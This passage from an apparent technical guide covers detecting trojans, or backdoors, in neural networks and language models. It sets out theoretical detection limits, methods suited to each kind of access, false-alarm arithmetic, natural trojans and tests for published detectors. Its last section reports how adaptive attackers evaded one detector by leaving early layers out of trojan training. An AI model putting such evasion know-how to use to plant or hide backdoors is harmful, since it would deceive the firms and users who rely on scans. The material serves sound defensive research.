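With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible probability of success is about 1 − cdε, or one half if that is larger. Here c is a constant, ε is the fraction of inputs the trojan affects, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. If d is 100 and the trojan affects one input in a million, dε is only 0.0001 and detection is nearly certain. If it affects one input in a hundred, dε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing. Large networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

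With realistic computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently. They also prove that none exists for logical circuits of reasonable size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network.

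Some classes allow a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 20 tests down receives about one input in a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends fewer than 0.1 percent of random inputs to that depth or beyond. A trojan that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves.

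All these guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, f might contain the odd behaviour and f* might be the version without it. The defender then couldn't tell which was the original. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the guarantees don't carry over directly.

The defender in this game also receives the triggered input, which someone deciding whether to accept a model would first have to find.

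## Choosing a procedure and interpreting its result

Every detection method is imperfect, and the examiner's access limits which ones are usable. The table lists a suggested first method for each kind of access, then a second that relies on different evidence.

| Access | First method | Second method | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base model | Subtract the weights and decode the main directions into words | Compare outputs on ordinary text and typical tasks | Low; the examiner fits a lens once per base | A trojan already in the base |
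| Base and clean fine-tunes | Compare the suspect's weight changes with those of the clean fine-tunes | Compare outputs, using the same clean fine-tunes to set the normal range | 6 to about 50 clean training runs | An attacker who knows the score |
| Labelled clean and trojaned models | Train a classifier on the weights | Search for a trigger | 50 to 500 training runs | Kinds of trojan missing from the collection |
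| Clean data only | Search for a trigger or, in a chat model, a fixed target sentence | Train a substitute reference from a public model | Minutes to days per model | Triggers and targets of a form the search doesn't cover |
| Suspect only | Make the model leak training text and test the strings that recur | Have a language model inspect and run the suspect | Up to two hours per audit | Triggers that the model doesn't recite |

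A second method helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. In Bulut's tests on 47 fully fine-tuned trojaned models, the language model flagged 39 from both the weight summary and the list of output changes. It flagged seven more only from the output changes and one only from the weight summary, so the two methods together caught all 47. Flagging a model on either result also causes more false alarms, up to about 2.8 percent of clean models in this case.

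TrojAI's organisers saw a similar benefit when they combined 17 detectors from three teams in one early round. The combination had a cross-entropy loss of 0.148, while combinations of a single team's detectors had losses 0.08 to 0.23 higher on average.

### A fine-tune with a stated purpose

Suppose a firm has paid a supplier to fine-tune a known open model to write better code for web requests. The firm has a trusted copy of the base model and a statement of the fine-tune's purpose.

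The firm should check that statement against its own order before looking at the results, because a supplier who planted a redirect could also describe it as a feature. The firm should also describe any permitted change specifically. When Bulut's brief allowed redirects to a domain other than the planted one, the language model still flagged 42 of the 47 trojaned models. When the brief allowed something unrelated, such as an extra request to a telemetry server, it flagged 14 of 15.

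The firm can then confirm that the suspect descends from the base and train some clean fine-tunes with the supplier's reported recipe. This takes little compute for small models. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about 90 seconds each.

For a full fine-tune, the firm can start with the weights and then compare outputs on tasks from its own work. For a LoRA adapter, it should rely on the outputs instead of Bulut's weight summary, which missed every trojaned adapter. The language model's review adds little time, with a median of 12 seconds.

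Because the supplier controls the weights, it has some influence over the page that the language model reads. Bulut did not test whether a supplier could use this influence to sway the verdict.

### An upload of unknown origin

Before testing an anonymous model for trojans, a hub should scan its files for malware and open them only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a supposed LoRA adapter on Hugging Face whose weight files ran hidden code when a standard loading function opened them. The code read sensitive files and contacted outside servers.

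The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or at most 1.3 percent. These are scanner findings rather than confirmed attacks, and they don't measure how many models have a trojan in their weights.

Next, the hub can compare the upload's weights with those of known base models to look for its parent. If it finds one, it can use the methods in the first row of the table, which are much better tested than those in the last row.

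Without a clean reference model, a defender can examine only the suspect model, and the training text it leaks may not contain the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of their six trojaned models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in the base model's. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. However, they ranked single tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner looks for longer recurring strings.

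The hub also needs a policy for unclear results. Tanveer's scanner labels a model "suspicious" if it finds anomalies but can't link them to a harmful action, and holds the model for review. During development, even a tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text, set off a false alarm. Because the scanner also gives this label to clean models, a hub that quarantined every "suspicious" upload would create a large backlog of harmless ones. The hub could reserve longer audits for widely downloaded models and uploads with other warning signs.

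### Confirming a flag

A flag is a reason to run further tests, which are much easier with a candidate trigger. The examiner should run them without network access or live tools, and read any generated code instead of executing it. Bulut checked for redirects by matching generated text against patterns.

The main measurement is the attack success rate. The examiner adds the candidate trigger to some ordinary prompts, adds a similar but harmless phrase to others, and leaves a third group unchanged. Bulut used 100 prompts of each kind to verify that the planted trojans worked. Running the same prompts through the base model or a clean fine-tune provides a control.

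| Suspect with candidate | Suspect with similar phrase | Base with candidate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Normal | Normal | Fine-tuning tied the behaviour to this phrase |
| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Normal | The trigger is broader than the phrase, or fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour generally |
| Misbehaves | Either | Misbehaves | The suspect shares a weakness or a trojan with its base |
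| Normal | Normal | Normal | The candidate is wrong or incomplete, or the trojan no longer works |

The success rate does not have to be close to 100 percent. If the behaviour appears on 20 of 100 prompts with the candidate trigger and 2 of 100 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But an examiner who tried 50 candidates and kept the best should repeat the test on new prompts, because the best of 50 will look good partly by luck.

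A fragment of the trigger may have no effect on its own. Khilar's method recovered "ledger" from a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", but the training data also paired "Safety ledger:" with honest answers. The examiner would have to try likely completions before dismissing the fragment.

Some methods describe the behaviour without suggesting a trigger, and trying every token to find one is a weak fallback. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three clean prompts and measured the change in the suspect model's first answer token relative to the base model's. The trigger ranked second in one of their six models and 1,196th or worse in the other five.

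Once the examiner knows what the model does, they can check whether its stated purpose covers that behavior. If it doesn't, the firm can reject the model without proving that anyone planted the behavior.

Trying to repair every flagged model can do more harm than checking it. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that two existing removal methods, both effective against trojans, reduced the accuracy of clean image classifiers by 20 to 31 percentage points on average.

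### How many flags are correct

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. If a share π of models has a trojan, and the detector flags a share d of trojaned models and f of clean ones, the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A detector using Bulut's weight summaries catches 85 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 2.2 percent of clean ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 models have trojans, it flags 85 of the 100 trojaned models and about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 85 of the 302 flags, or 28 percent, are correct. If only 0.1 percent of the models have trojans, the share falls to about 4 percent.

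The next table adds the upper confidence bound on Bulut's false positive rate and two other detectors whose results Bulut cites. One is an agent that reads the fine-tuning data and queries both models. The other is a language model trained to read the raw weights of tiny networks.

| Detector | Trojaned or malicious models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1% are bad | Correct flags if 0.1% are bad |
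|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight summary | 85% | 2.2% | 28% | 4% |
| Weight summary, upper bound on false positives | 85% | 4.07% | 17% | 2% |
| Auditing agent | 56% | 1% | 36% | 5% |
| Reader of tiny networks | 94% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

The detectors were tested differently, so the table doesn't show which is best, but it does show that a low false positive rate can matter more than a high detection rate. The auditing agent misses nearly half of the malicious models, yet a larger share of its flags are correct than of the weight summary's. But its 1 percent false positive rate comes from audits of only five benign models.

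If 0.1 percent of models have trojans and a detector catches 85 percent of those, it needs a false positive rate of about 0.085 percent for half of its flags to be correct. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm.

Adding a follow-up test is an easier way to raise the share of flags that are correct, provided it makes different mistakes from the first test. When comparing outputs, Bulut's language model flagged 1 of 160 clean models. If those errors were independent of the ones it made when reviewing weights, a follow-up output comparison would leave only one or two of the 217 false alarms and about 83 of the 85 correct flags. Repeating the same review would help much less. The language model flagged seven clean models from their weights, and it flagged five of them again under different instructions. When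 Bulut submitted 31 pages a second time, every verdict was the same.

Nobody knows what share of models on a hub are trojaned, and a firm can't assume that its supplier resembles the average uploader. The calculation is most useful for estimating how many flags someone will have to investigate under different assumptions.

### What a negative scan leaves open

In the 1 percent example, about 9,698 models pass the scan, and 15 of them have a trojan. A pass therefore reduces the chance of a trojan from 1 percent to about 0.15 percent, but only for the kind of trojan used to measure the detection rate.

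Bulut's language model flagged only 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviours that another language model had proposed. One behaviour disabled an error check in the generated code, and the other added an outside address to web requests. If all trojans were like those in the 16 models, a pass would reduce the chance that a model has a trojan from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. For the one-character change to a host name, which the language model never caught, a pass would leave that chance almost unchanged.

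A useful scan report therefore names the triggers, target behaviours and training methods on which the examiner tested the detector. It makes a claim that someone can check, such as "no fixed-sentence trojan found", instead of calling the model "clean", which suggests that the scan covered everything. The firm in the example can extend the coverage by copying the base model, planting trojans that would matter to its business in the copies, and testing whether its procedure finds them.

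### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion can find a real trigger-like weakness that nobody planted. For example, if a classifier learned from photographs in which cows usually stood on grass, adding grass to other pictures might make it label them "cow", much as a planted patch would. Trigger inversion measures how a change to the input affects the output, which doesn't show whether the association came from an attacker or from ordinary training.

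Reese and colleagues looked for signs of such weaknesses among TrojAI's clean models. For each of 12 rounds, they counted the clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified as trojaned. These made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models in nine rounds and 1 to 3 percent in the other three.

Different detectors often misjudged the same models. In one TrojAI image round, these models tended to have undergone stronger training against adversarial examples. In a text round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in the round. TrojAI's analysis doesn't establish whether the reviews created natural trojans or the detectors performed poorly on an unfamiliar dataset.

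In a more direct test, the researchers searched clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from a later round for patches that would change the predicted sign. Large patches in the corner of the image often worked on clean models, probably because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, similar in size and position to the planted triggers, were less reliable. Apart from those that resembled a planted trigger in their effect, none succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

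Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the scores in the traffic-sign round, but elsewhere in the report they say that such weaknesses often caused false positives. Both statements may be true, because that round had only one commonly misjudged clean model out of 108. The patch test therefore provides little evidence about the rounds in which such models were common.

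There is less evidence of natural trojans in large language models. TrojAI's chapter on the subject measures attention in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models with planted triggers, but doesn't test for natural ones. The shared errors on grocery reviews came from smaller text classifiers. Jailbreaks show that clean chat models also have exploitable weaknesses, but a jailbreak may not work as consistently as a planted trigger.

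A high success rate is evidence that someone planted the trigger, but not proof, and a low rate doesn't rule it out. An examiner can learn more by training a clean model on similar data and testing the same trigger on it. If the trigger works on both models, ordinary training is the more likely cause. The weakness may still be dangerous, so the result is more useful for deciding whether to blame the supplier than whether to use the model.

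### Checks for a published detector

Before relying on a detector, an examiner should look for the following tests in its evaluation:

- **Enough clean models, tested under the same conditions.** *LoRA as Oracle* reports that its detector correctly abstained on about three-quarters of 48 clean models, which implies false alarms on the rest. The paper's earlier results had all assumed a trojaned model. In Tanveer's initial test of eight models, the scanner had no reference for any of the clean ones but had one for some of the trojaned ones, so the reference may explain part of the difference in verdicts.
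- **Clean models from other training recipes.** A change of learning rate can cause misses as well as false alarms. An earlier version of Khilar's method skipped matrices that had changed unusually little. When a trojaned model had trained at a quarter of the usual rate, it skipped every matrix and returned no trigger.
- **Controls that saw the trigger or the target words.** Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models show why this matters. The controls also have to challenge the detector. Bulut trained 640 clean models on data containing the word "invalid" without any hidden rule, and the language model flagged only five. But the word almost never appeared in the summaries of such models, so the test says little about how the language model would have handled it.
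- **Held-out types of trigger.** Detectors can overfit to familiar trojans, and new wording alone is a limited test. Khilar's method recovered part of the trigger from all 12 models with phrases invented after its scoring formula was fixed. All four phrases, such as "Harbor manifest:", had the same two-word form as many of the earlier ones.
- **Weak trojans.** In a question-answering round, TrojAI's detectors performed almost as well on unreliable trojans as on reliable ones, with a median loss in AUROC of less than 0.05. The leading detectors for large language models varied much more, so researchers need to run this test separately for each type of model.
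- **Adaptive attackers.** The evaluation should report whether evasion weakens the trojan. Khilar left the first 13 layers out of the trojan's training, then filled them with other changes, and the method failed on all 16 such models. Filling the layers with changes from a real clean fine-tune destroyed the trojan in four of eight models. Filling them with random noise left it fully effective in all eight.
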